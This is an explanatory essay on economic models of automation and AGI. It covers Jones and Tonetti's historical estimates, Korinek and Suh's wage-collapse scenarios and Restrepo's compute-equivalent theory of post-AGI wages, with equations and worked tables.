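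A single job can also contain weak links. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones gives the example of radiology. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and a radiologist who reads them faster has more time for the others. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a machine can take over their whole job.

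### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They used official US data on output, capital, labour and income shares for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, progress comes from machines getting better at particular tasks, people getting better at particular tasks, and improvements in everything else.

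No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for a sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. For private business, this gave the rise from 33 to 81 per cent. Each year since 1950, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did, a fairly stable rate that slowed slightly after 2000. This is close to the constant fraction that Aghion and colleagues had assumed.

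Labour-augmenting productivity, the effective amount of labour each worker provides, grew by 2.3 per cent a year. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, concentrating labour on fewer tasks adds x / (1 − σ) to this growth rate. With x = 1.7 per cent and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4 per cent, slightly more than the total growth. Everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, therefore contributed about −0.1 per cent a year. These figures exclude gains from better schooling, which the official data have already removed. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today is little better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

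They also find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In their paper, the act of automating a task adds nothing to productivity, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. If it improves by 3.6 per cent a year relative to the worker, after 20 years it does the job at half the cost.

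Jones and Tonetti measure that gain by asking what would have happened if the list of automated tasks had been frozen in 1950 while machines kept improving at those tasks. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain, was actually 1.2 per cent a year. Under the freeze, at least 87 per cent of it would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42 per cent.

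The result is less certain than these precise numbers make it look. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. They also have to assume that firms tended to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. In their published instructions, which are for the car industry, they asked only for tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. Data collected this way cannot show whether new tasks for workers mattered, so they cannot be used to choose between Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation and Baumol's.

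### How large is σ?

Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti use as an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms can shift towards products and methods that rely more on tasks already automated, or they can automate more tasks. σ covers only the first response, while estimates for capital and labour can include both, so σ should be smaller.

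Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates: 0.3 from a survey of the literature by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from a study by Alwyn Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from a study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They choose 0.3. If the highest estimates are right, the bound still allows 0.3, but it also allows values at which free automation of half the economy multiplies output by five or ten.

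Their second piece of evidence is computers' share of income in private business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, the collapse in the price of computing should have raised that share. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for the uses people have found for computers so far, but much weaker evidence about whether it is 0.2 or 0.7.

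A higher σ also fits poorly with their own measurements. At σ = 0.5, automation would have added 3.4 per cent a year to labour-augmenting productivity, which grew by only 2.3 per cent a year. Everything else would have had to get worse by about 1 per cent a year for seven decades. Either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation, and the data are not enough to determine which.

Much of the argument about AI and σ confuses substitution between workers and machines within a task with substitution between tasks. In a task model, a machine that can do a task already replaces the worker in that task completely. The measured elasticity between labour and automation is low because machines cannot yet do the other tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that perfect substitution between the two lies far above existing estimates, but this is not a strong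 objection to Korinek's formula for the AI age, with its L + M. The formula requires machines to become able to do every task, and σ between tasks could stay at 0.3 throughout. Past estimates are therefore useful for predicting how costly the remaining human tasks will be, but very little use for predicting how long any will remain.

### The growth path that Jones and Tonetti project

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let research improve machines, which leads to more automation, more output and more research. They run this model in two versions. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth. (Jones and Tonetti's January draft had put this gain at 19 per cent, and they warn that the numbers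 may change again.)

In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if people can eventually automate every task. Jones's May slides raise the 2040 figure to 13 per cent. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better read as the number of years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the computer industry's pace.

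Growth in the very long run depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If no tasks do, growth explodes. In the slower version, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so growth data would be almost no help during that time in telling which path the economy was on.

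Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think weak links are unlikely to prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible. (They later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.) They point out that when tasks are complements, automating the last ones raises output far more than automating the first. With σ = 0.5 and plenty of capital, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by 23 per cent, while going from 80 to 90 per cent automated quadruples it. Growth stays steady only if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which means fewer tasks each year. If they took over the same *number* of tasks every year, growth would accelerate even with a low σ.

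Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects that slowdown to end, with growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because robots able to do general physical work should arrive around 2030. After that, σ between human and automated tasks would stop mattering, since the remaining weak links would be things like energy. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes once the last human tasks are gone. Bayesian Investor and Jones and Tonetti disagree mainly about when this will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on calming confused patients at night, rewiring old houses and running kindergartens for several decades. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot car won the American military's desert race in 2005. Bayesian Investor replies that the historical data end between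 2017 and 2023, too early to show how machines that can learn almost any task will affect the trend.

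## What happens to wages as machines take over nearly all tasks?

When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, wages can rise indefinitely while people do fewer and fewer tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when wages would stop rising. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, wages can rise for years and then lose most of their value, sometimes well before AGI arrives.

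The economist Robin Hanson had described a similar rise and fall in wages in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers first take the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage. While computers do few jobs, their progress makes the other jobs more valuable and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, unless people keep an unlimited advantage in the last jobs or customers insist on human service. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years and calculated that world growth would rise from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year.

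### Ranking tasks by compute

Korinek and Suh extend the task model to explain why machines take over some tasks before others. Each task has a complexity, i, which is the compute a machine needs to perform it. At any date, machines can do every task with complexity below I, the automation frontier. The frontier rises exponentially, as in Moore's law, under which computer chips double in efficiency about every two years. Φ is the fraction of tasks below the frontier.

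Below the frontier, one unit of capital does exactly as much as one unit of labour. Above it, only labour counts:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i is below I

y(i) = ℓ(i) if i is above I

Here y(i) is how much of task i gets done, and k(i) and ℓ(i) are the capital and labour assigned to it. The tasks are complements (σ < 1). All workers are alike, and capital can move freely between the tasks machines can do.

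### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose first that everybody works above the frontier. Firms then spread K units of capital over a fraction Φ of the tasks and L units of labour over the rest. Each machine task gets K/Φ and each human task gets L/(1−Φ). Output is

Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 and A = 1, this is the formula used earlier for Aghion and colleagues. The wage w and the return on a unit of capital R are the two marginal products, and their ratio is

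w / R = [(K/Φ) / (L/(1−Φ))]^(1/σ).

A worker earns more than a machine as long as each machine task has more capital than each human task has labour. This condition simplifies to

Φ < K / (K + L).

Labour is scarce while people's share of the tasks is larger than their share of the combined stock of workers and machines. With ten machines per worker, people are one-eleventh of that stock, so labour stays scarce until machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks.

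Beyond that point, people would earn less than machines if they all stayed in the human tasks. Some of them therefore move to tasks machines can also do, until every task has the same amount of labour and capital combined. Output becomes

Y = A · (K + L)

and a worker earns the same as a machine, w = R = A. This is Korinek's formula for the age of AI, in a simplified form, but it now applies before machines can do everything. A few tasks may still be beyond any machine, and they no longer raise the wage, because there are more than enough people to do them.

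The threshold at which workers lose their advantage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. Making tasks stronger complements changes how high the wage climbs before that point but doesn't delay it. The elasticity matters more in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, where it measures how easily AI capital as a whole replaces labour. There, wages fall if the two are perfect substitutes and rise if they are complements, though labour's share falls in both cases within the range the calibration covers. Korinek and Suh's model shows how an economy could move from one case to the other without a change in σ.

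Some economists respond to forecasts of falling wages by arguing that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so trade with machines will always benefit both sides. Korinek accepts this but points out that having a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at some tasks, yet the engine destroyed most of their economic value.

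### Why the wage falls so suddenly

Korinek and Suh illustrate the two regions with ten units of capital, one unit of labour, σ = 0.2 and A = 1. The table applies their formulas to these values, changing only the frontier.

| Tasks machines can do | Labour in each human task | Capital in each machine task | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
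| 50% | 2.0 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 2.38 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 6.62 | 0.07 |
| 83% | 5.9 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 6.75 | 0.19 |
| 87% | 7.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 4.42 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| 10/11 or more | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The wage peaks at about 6.8, when machines can do 82 per cent of the tasks. It then falls by 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent of them. Output rises by about a third over the same period, and the owners of capital receive all of that increase as well as income that previously went to workers.

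As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, the wage rises only if the gain in output outweighs the displacement of workers. The gain easily outweighs the displacement in the top half of the table, because capital is so plentiful that one more unit is worth almost nothing.

Near the threshold, people do so few tasks that automating a few more greatly increases the labour in each one left. Raising the automated share of tasks from 82 to 91 per cent halves the number of human tasks and doubles the labour in each, while the capital in each machine task falls by only a tenth. At 82 per cent, a machine task has about 2.2 times as much capital as a human task has labour. With σ = 0.2, the wage ratio is the fifth power of that number, so a worker earns 51 times as much as a machine. At the threshold the number is 1, so a worker earns the same as a machine. Relative wages fall this steeply because the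 tasks are strong complements, which is also why they were so high when labour was scarce.

Wages rise and fall less when tasks are weaker complements and there is less capital. With one unit of capital, one of labour and σ = 0.5, the wage peaks at 1.46 and falls back to 1 once machines can do half the tasks. Output then stops rising at 2, compared with an elevenfold rise in the table, because there are no spare machines to take on more tasks.

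### The race between automation and capital

So far we have assumed a fixed number of machines. If people build more as the frontier advances, the threshold K/(K + L) rises, and labour can stay scarce for longer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates how much this matters. In its benchmark scenario, wages rise by 2.8 per cent if firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price, but fall by 9 to 10 per cent if the capital stock is fixed. In that case, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks while capital gets more expensive, so automating a task saves 3 or 4 per cent of its cost instead of 20.

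Korinek and Suh calculate a lower bound for the wage, where nobody ever adds to the capital stock, and an upper bound, where capital is so abundant that its return only just covers depreciation and compensates people for waiting. Their simulations start with K = 4.6, L = 1, σ = 0.5 and A = 0.5, with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and a wage of 1.40. The next table gives both bounds for these values.

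| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital never grows | Wage with the most capital people would build |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 13.7 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1,134 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The upper bound on the wage rises without limit as automation approaches 100 per cent, then drops to A when machines can do every task. Reaching the bound at 99 per cent automation would take about 1,900 times the economy's original capital. The last row, where capital can do every task as well as labour and the wage is A, is the firmest result in the paper because it holds however much people save.

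With these starting values, the wage would fall from the first year if capital stopped growing, because the wage peaks at 58 per cent automation when the capital stock is fixed. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the actual economy has not yet reached the peak, so further automation would still raise average wages. It derives a wage-maximising labour share that depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. Korinek and Suh did not set out to estimate where the economy stands, so their starting point is weak evidence against that estimate, but the peak is evidently hard to locate.

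It is also uncertain how close the threshold is. At the start of the simulations, labour would stop being scarce at 82 per cent automation, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81 per cent of tasks in American private business. Their estimate also implies a higher ratio of effective capital to labour, which raises the threshold, so it doesn't mean that a collapse is imminent. Combined with the recent labour share of 58 per cent, it implies a threshold of about 96 per cent if σ = 0.5, or 90 per cent if σ = 0.3.

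### Saving and growth after full automation

In the full model, households decide how much to consume and how much to invest. Their consumption grows at the rate

(R − ρ − δ) / η.

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 2, a 1 per cent rise in consumption makes an additional unit worth 2 per cent less. A higher η makes people who expect to be rich less willing to save, which slows growth.

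Once labour is permanently no longer scarce, R equals A, so long-run growth is (A − ρ − δ)/η. Korinek and Suh set ρ at 4 per cent and δ at 10 per cent. With A = 0.5 and η = 2, growth is 18 per cent a year.

The 18 per cent growth rate depends heavily on how much people save. For the economy to grow that fast, households in the model must invest 56 per cent of output, more than twice what 2 per cent growth requires at the start. If they invested a fifth, as in the earlier examples, each unit of capital would produce 0.5 units of output, of which 0.1 would become new capital. That would only replace what wears out, and growth would die away. High returns might persuade people to invest much more than they do now, especially if a few rich owners receive most of the income, but the model assumes this behaviour.

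### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for the frontier. They took the dates in the second and third from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in step with output | Grows by about 2% a year |
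| Baseline AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Growth rises to 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Capital builds up until labour is scarce again |

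In every scenario where wages collapse, the wage falls 64 per cent, from 1.40 to A, which is 0.5, leaving workers poorer in absolute terms. The labour share also approaches zero in the two AGI scenarios.

The bout of automation shows that a collapse in wages need not be permanent. Machines become able to do many tasks before there are enough machines to do them all, and the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Later, capital accumulates faster than the last tasks disappear, and the wage rises above A again. A worker who lost a job in the second year might wait most of a decade for this recovery and would need some other income until then.

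The aggressive scenario is hard to reconcile with Korinek's expectations. In his policy paper of the same year, he writes that robots able to do any human task are probably more than five years away. If AI automates office work first and physical work much later, the bout-of-automation scenario describes the first years better.

### Why a thick tail of hard tasks keeps wages rising

In the two AGI scenarios there is a hardest task, and the frontier eventually passes it. In the business-as-usual scenario there is always a harder one. The fraction of tasks more complex than I is

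1 − Φ = I^(−λ).

This is a Pareto distribution. A small λ gives it a thick tail, with many very complex tasks. If the frontier rises at rate g, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks at the constant rate λg. A thicker tail and slower progress in compute both slow automation in the same way, by lowering λg. The abstract published by the National Bureau of Economic Research accordingly says wages may rise for ever if automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly".

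People's share of the combined stock of workers and machines also shrinks, at roughly the rate at which capital grows. Labour stays scarce only if human tasks disappear more slowly than that. With the simulation's values, capital can grow at up to 18 per cent a year, so the threshold for automation is 18 per cent. A second threshold is (1 − σ) times the first, or 9 per cent. The table shows long-run wage growth on either side of it.

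| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wage collapses to A |

When λg is below 9 per cent, capital keeps up with automation, and wages grow at a rate of λg/(1 − σ). Faster automation then raises wage growth because the economy has plenty of machines to do the newly automated tasks. When λg is between 9 and 18 per cent, machines are the scarcer input. Wages then grow at a rate of (0.18 − λg)/σ, so faster automation slows their growth.

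In this middle range wages grow for ever but more slowly than output, so the labour share must fall towards zero. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives the limit of the labour share as one, but in their proof it is capital's share that approaches one.

### Fixed resources and automated research

A thick tail is no longer enough once production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input M, for minerals or matter, with a weight of 10 per cent in output:

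Y = A · [the task formula above, without A]^0.9 · M^0.1

Each additional machine now has fewer minerals to work with and adds less to output. Once the return on capital falls to ρ + δ, people stop adding to the capital stock. But the frontier keeps moving, and machines sooner or later take over so many tasks that labour is no longer scarce. In the business-as-usual scenario, which otherwise gives steady growth, wages now peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. The wage eventually settles at ρ + δ, or 0.14, compared with 0.5 after a collapse without fixed resources.

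This extension adds minerals to Korinek's account as the next limit after labour. The result is stark partly because technology, A, never improves and the weight of minerals in production never falls. The weight of land in English production fell during industrialisation, and if the same happened to minerals, capital could keep growing for longer.

In another extension, technology does improve. Machines take over research tasks as well as production tasks, and research raises A. Korinek and Suh write Γ for the fraction of research tasks that machines can do and θ for how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth accelerates until output becomes infinite in finite time once

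Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1.

If machines do 61 per cent of production tasks and existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders research (θ = 0), they need to do more than 39 per cent of research tasks. If each idea makes the next one harder to find (θ = −1), they need to do more than 78 per cent. The proof assumes σ = 1 and no depreciation.

Wages explode along with output, since the wage never falls below A. Workers gain even after labour stops being scarce, although their share of income falls. The two extensions therefore give opposite answers about wages in the long run. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to eventually limit both production and research, but they leave a model combining the two for later work.

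### Jobs that people keep for people

Society could also reserve some tasks for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If 5 per cent of tasks were reserved permanently, the upper-bound formula would give a long-run wage of about 49, or 35 times its starting value. Output would then stop growing, because A is constant.

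That calculation treats the reserved tasks as essential, with σ = 0.5 between them and everything else. It would be far too optimistic if people responded to expensive human therapists by using a machine. Korinek expects some of this. His policy paper gives eight reasons why demand for human work might survive AGI, and he considers four of them temporary:

- delays in building and adopting machines
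- knowledge that nobody has written down
- distrust of machines
- laws that require a human

The other four are the wish for authentic human contact, interest in human athletes and performers, religion, and the need for people to judge whether AI follows human values. These may last longer, but customers would have to turn down better and better machines to keep a human childminder or therapist. He expects AI to erode several of these niches too.

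A government could instead slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages grow fastest if machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Starting from the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wants the highest wage growth lets automation run freely until year 14 and then holds it to that pace. Wages then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually approaches 100 per cent of what the economy could have produced. If automation ran freely, the extra output could make everyone better off through taxes on the owners of machines and direct payments to workers, provided that governments can collect and distribute the money.

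### Workers with different skills

All workers are identical in the main model, so they benefit equally when human tasks become more valuable. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption by giving each worker a maximum level of task complexity. Once the automation frontier passes that level, the worker can do only what machines do and earns A. The other workers share the remaining tasks and earn more.

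If the tail is thick and skills also have no upper limit, a shrinking minority of workers earns more and more while almost everyone else ends up earning A. The average wage could then rise while most people's wages collapse. Education offers limited protection, because workers with more training lose more when that training becomes useless. If skills do have an upper limit, even the most capable workers eventually earn A, even if there are harder tasks above that limit.

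### Compute that can't do other work

The main model assumes that existing capital, such as a lorry or a lathe, can be turned into a server as soon as machines can do a new task. Korinek and Suh also consider compute as specific capital, which firms have to build for the tasks it will do. The distinction matters when AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, as they think happened with large language models.

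To illustrate the argument, suppose ten units of ordinary capital do half of all tasks and one unit of labour does the rest, with σ = 0.5 and A = 1. A breakthrough then makes half of the human tasks automatable, but the compute to do them does not exist yet.

| Units of compute built | Wage | Return on a unit of compute | Return on a unit of ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0.03 |
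| 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 1.11 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first unit of compute competes directly with people for the same tasks, so the wage falls. By the time there is one full unit, everyone has left those tasks. Further compute makes the remaining human work more valuable, so the wage rises, while the return on compute falls. At five units, compute earns the same return as other capital.

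This argument supports Korinek's side of the disagreement with Restrepo more fully than the price of a single chip does. Scarce compute earns very high returns for a while, the high returns attract all new investment, and the investment ends the scarcity. But the argument assumes that a unit of output can always be turned into a unit of compute, however much the economy builds. Korinek and Suh note that chips depend on raw materials that cannot be reproduced. If those materials made each additional chip more expensive, high returns could last much longer.

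### Are the tasks fixed, and does compute measure their difficulty?

The list of tasks never changes in this model, and Hanson did not consider new kinds of jobs either. New tasks that only people could do would lower Φ and make labour scarcer, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue has happened in the past. They would slow a collapse in wages, or prevent one if they appeared fast enough. But they would not protect wages after AGI as Korinek and Suh define it, because machines could do each new task as soon as somebody invented it.

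People in the model also never get better at the tasks they keep. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that labour income need not disappear as machines approach full automation. AI can offset the shrinking number of tasks by making people sufficiently more productive at those that remain, as can the accumulation of enough capital.

Full automation lowers the wage to A only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. A forum post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, points out that capital might be able to produce everything alone and still be more productive alongside people. In the function Y = K + √(K·L), for example, machines alone produce K, but a worker's marginal product is ½√(K/L), which rises as capital accumulates, while the labour share falls towards zero. Defending such a function for an economy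 with AGI requires saying what people would add that another machine could not. The most plausible candidates are the human contact and human performers on Korinek's list.

Measuring a task's difficulty by the compute it requires is the most original part of the model and the least tested. Nobody has estimated λ, and the simulations don't require an estimate because they use only the product λg or a date for AGI. The business-as-usual scenario requires λg to be 1 per cent, which halves the number of human tasks in 69 years. Korinek puts recent growth in the effective compute used to train leading AI models, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware, at about tenfold a year. At that pace, the compute frontier would rise by a factor of 10^69 while human tasks halved. Moore's law alone would raise it by a factor of more than 20 billion. Either the tail of hard tasks is extremely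 thick, or growth in compute will slow, or automation will become much faster than it has been.

The historical record also fits the model poorly. Training compute has doubled about every six months since around 2010, four times the pace of Moore's law. If λ is constant and the frontier follows training compute, automation should have sped up about fourfold. But Jones and Tonetti find that it slowed slightly after 2000. Given the weaknesses of their data, this is only moderate evidence against the model.

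Part of the explanation may be that machines often lack something other than compute. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, they lack data. Wages there stagnate in the long run if tasks are sufficiently strong complements, because the economy then produces more of the tasks with little data, including those that people do. In Korinek and Suh's model, complementarity between tasks (σ below 1) does not have this effect, and wages rise for ever if automation is slow. Korinek's example of restoring antique clocks also has little to do with compute. Robots might learn this work late because the market is small and restorers have written down little of what they know.

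Compute also plays a small role in Korinek and Suh's model once machines can do a task. A task's complexity determines when machines can first do it, but after that one unit of capital does as much of the hardest task as of the easiest, even if the hardest needs a million times as much compute. Restrepo's model instead includes the cost of the compute each task uses, which changes what a worker is worth after AGI.

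## What sets output and wages once computation can do all essential work?

Some tasks take far more compute than others, even when machines can do all of them. Adding up a column of figures takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, uses these differences to work out who does which task after AGI and what people earn.

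### Two premises and two kinds of work

If L people work on a task and firms also assign Q units of compute to it, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where α is the compute it takes to match one worker. As long as nobody knows how to automate the task, α is infinite.

Restrepo's first premise is that α eventually becomes finite for every task and settles at a final value. This is how he defines AGI, meaning that people know how to turn compute into any kind of work, though some work may be too expensive to be worth automating. His second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

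The first premise covers physical work, because he assumes that computers can control suitable machines. Where necessary, he treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy. The premise also covers work that depends on human contact. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient well, is available at any hour and never gets tired, and he doubts that people would still insist on a human one. If it takes a huge amount of compute to make up for the lack of a human, α is very high but still finite.

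Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it to grow without limit too. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. He suggests that this kind includes crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

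A bottleneck in this sense need not limit output. With Y = √(X₁·X₂), output can grow forever while X₂ stays fixed, but the second task is still a bottleneck because an extra unit of X₂ becomes more and more valuable. Every task is also a bottleneck in any model with a constant, finite elasticity of substitution σ, including Korinek and Suh's, even if σ is above 1. Calling hospitality supplementary is therefore a strong claim, because it means there is a limit to what people would pay for an extra hour of it, however rich they become.

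### An economy with two tasks

Suppose output is Y = √(X₁·X₂), and matching a worker takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 and 4 units in task 2. Each of the 100 workers can do either task. Before AGI, 50 work on each task, output is 50 and the wage is 0.5.

Once computers can do both tasks, a person working on task 1 saves 1 unit of compute and a person working on task 2 saves 4. Everyone therefore works on task 2, and the whole workforce is worth 400 units of compute. The economy has Q + 400 units to divide between the tasks, and it gets the most output by spending half on each. This gives X₁ = (Q + 400)/2 and X₂ = (Q + 400)/8, so that

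Y = (Q + 400) / 4.

This formula adds people and compute, whereas the original multiplies the two kinds of work. One more worker frees 4 units of compute, each of which produces a quarter of a unit of output, so the wage is 1 unit of output whether the economy has a thousand units of compute or a million.

The new formula applies once Q reaches 400. With less compute than that, people already do as much of task 2 as the economy needs, and all the compute goes to task 1.

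| Compute | Who does the work | Output | Wage | Output from one more unit of compute | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do both tasks | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 100 | Computers do task 1, people task 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 225 | Computers do task 1, people task 2 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 400 | Computers are about to start on task 2 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 50% |
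| 3,600 | Computers do task 1 and most of task 2 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 39,600 | Computers do task 1 and nearly all of task 2 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1% |

Restrepo called his paper *We Won't be Missed* because output depends less and less on workers towards the bottom of this table. If half the workers stopped working before AGI, output would halve. In the last row, the same loss would reduce output from 10,000 to 9,950.

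He proves the same result for any production function with constant returns to scale. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A · [Q + the sum over all skills of CEU(s) · H(s)]

where A is the output from one more unit of compute and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute needed to replace a skill in the most compute-hungry task it can do. People with skill s earn A · CEU(s), which in the example is 0.25 × 4 = 1.

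Better algorithms need not lower this wage. If both tasks took half as much compute, each worker would save 2 units instead of 4, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 1. The wage depends on how much the tasks differ in how much compute they take. If both took the same amount, it would be 0.5, as before AGI. The whole gain in the example comes from people moving to the task where they save the most compute.

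Workers who cannot move between tasks may lose. Suppose that 50 of the workers can do only task 1 and the other 50 only task 2. Each worker earns 0.5 before AGI. Afterwards, each worker in the first group earns 0.25 and each in the second earns 1. Total wages rise from 50 to 62.5, but pay halves for the first group.

### Why people do not keep a bottleneck to themselves

Between 100 and 400 units of compute in the table, computers specialise in task 1 and people in task 2, as David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage seems to suggest they should. If this specialisation continued, the economy with 39,600 units would produce only 1,990 instead of 10,000, because it would have 396 times as much of task 1 as of task 2. A worker's contribution would be worth almost 10 units of output, and a firm could replace it with compute worth 0.1. Firms would therefore soon start using compute for task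 2 as well.

Restrepo's general proof works in much the same way. The economy can always spread its compute evenly over all tasks, so output grows at least in proportion to compute. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed and its value would rise without limit. Once algorithms have stopped improving, the value of compute in its other uses cannot rise as compute becomes more plentiful. Eventually, moving some compute to the bottleneck adds more value than keeping it in those other uses.

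Ricardo's theory still holds in this case. In his example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, as computers do here.

Noah Smith's Noahpinion article *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes a careful version of the argument that comparative advantage will protect workers. He thinks people might keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, provided something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on energy and land for data centres. Restrepo's model limits compute in this way, and everyone who wants to work does. But in the example, a permanent cap on compute at 400 units would not raise the wage above 1, though it would hold labour's share at 50 per cent.

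### The work computers leave alone

To see what happens to supplementary work, add live music to the example. Let B be the output of the two original tasks and M the amount of music, with

Y = B + B·M / (B + M).

An extra unit of music never adds more than 1 unit to output, however large B becomes. Suppose replacing a musician takes 10 units of compute. That compute would produce about 2.5 units of output elsewhere, so nobody automates music, and a musician's wage approaches 1 as the economy grows. If replacing a musician took only 2 units of compute, computers would play music too, and musicians would earn about 0.54.

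The cost of replacing workers with compute therefore caps their pay, and people whose work nobody automates earn less than that. Restrepo explains that so many people are already available to do this work that their labour is too cheap to be worth using compute to replace.

Restrepo says only that growth may not depend on a large part of what people do today, and that firms may never automate that part. He does not estimate how much human work is supplementary, and the results above hold even if none is. Lichtenberg's *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (2026) turns his claim into a prediction about most human work.

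### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. In the table above, compute is the limit. Algorithms for both tasks already exist, but firms wait to use them until they have enough compute to make automation worthwhile. In this case, wages change smoothly and total wages never fall.

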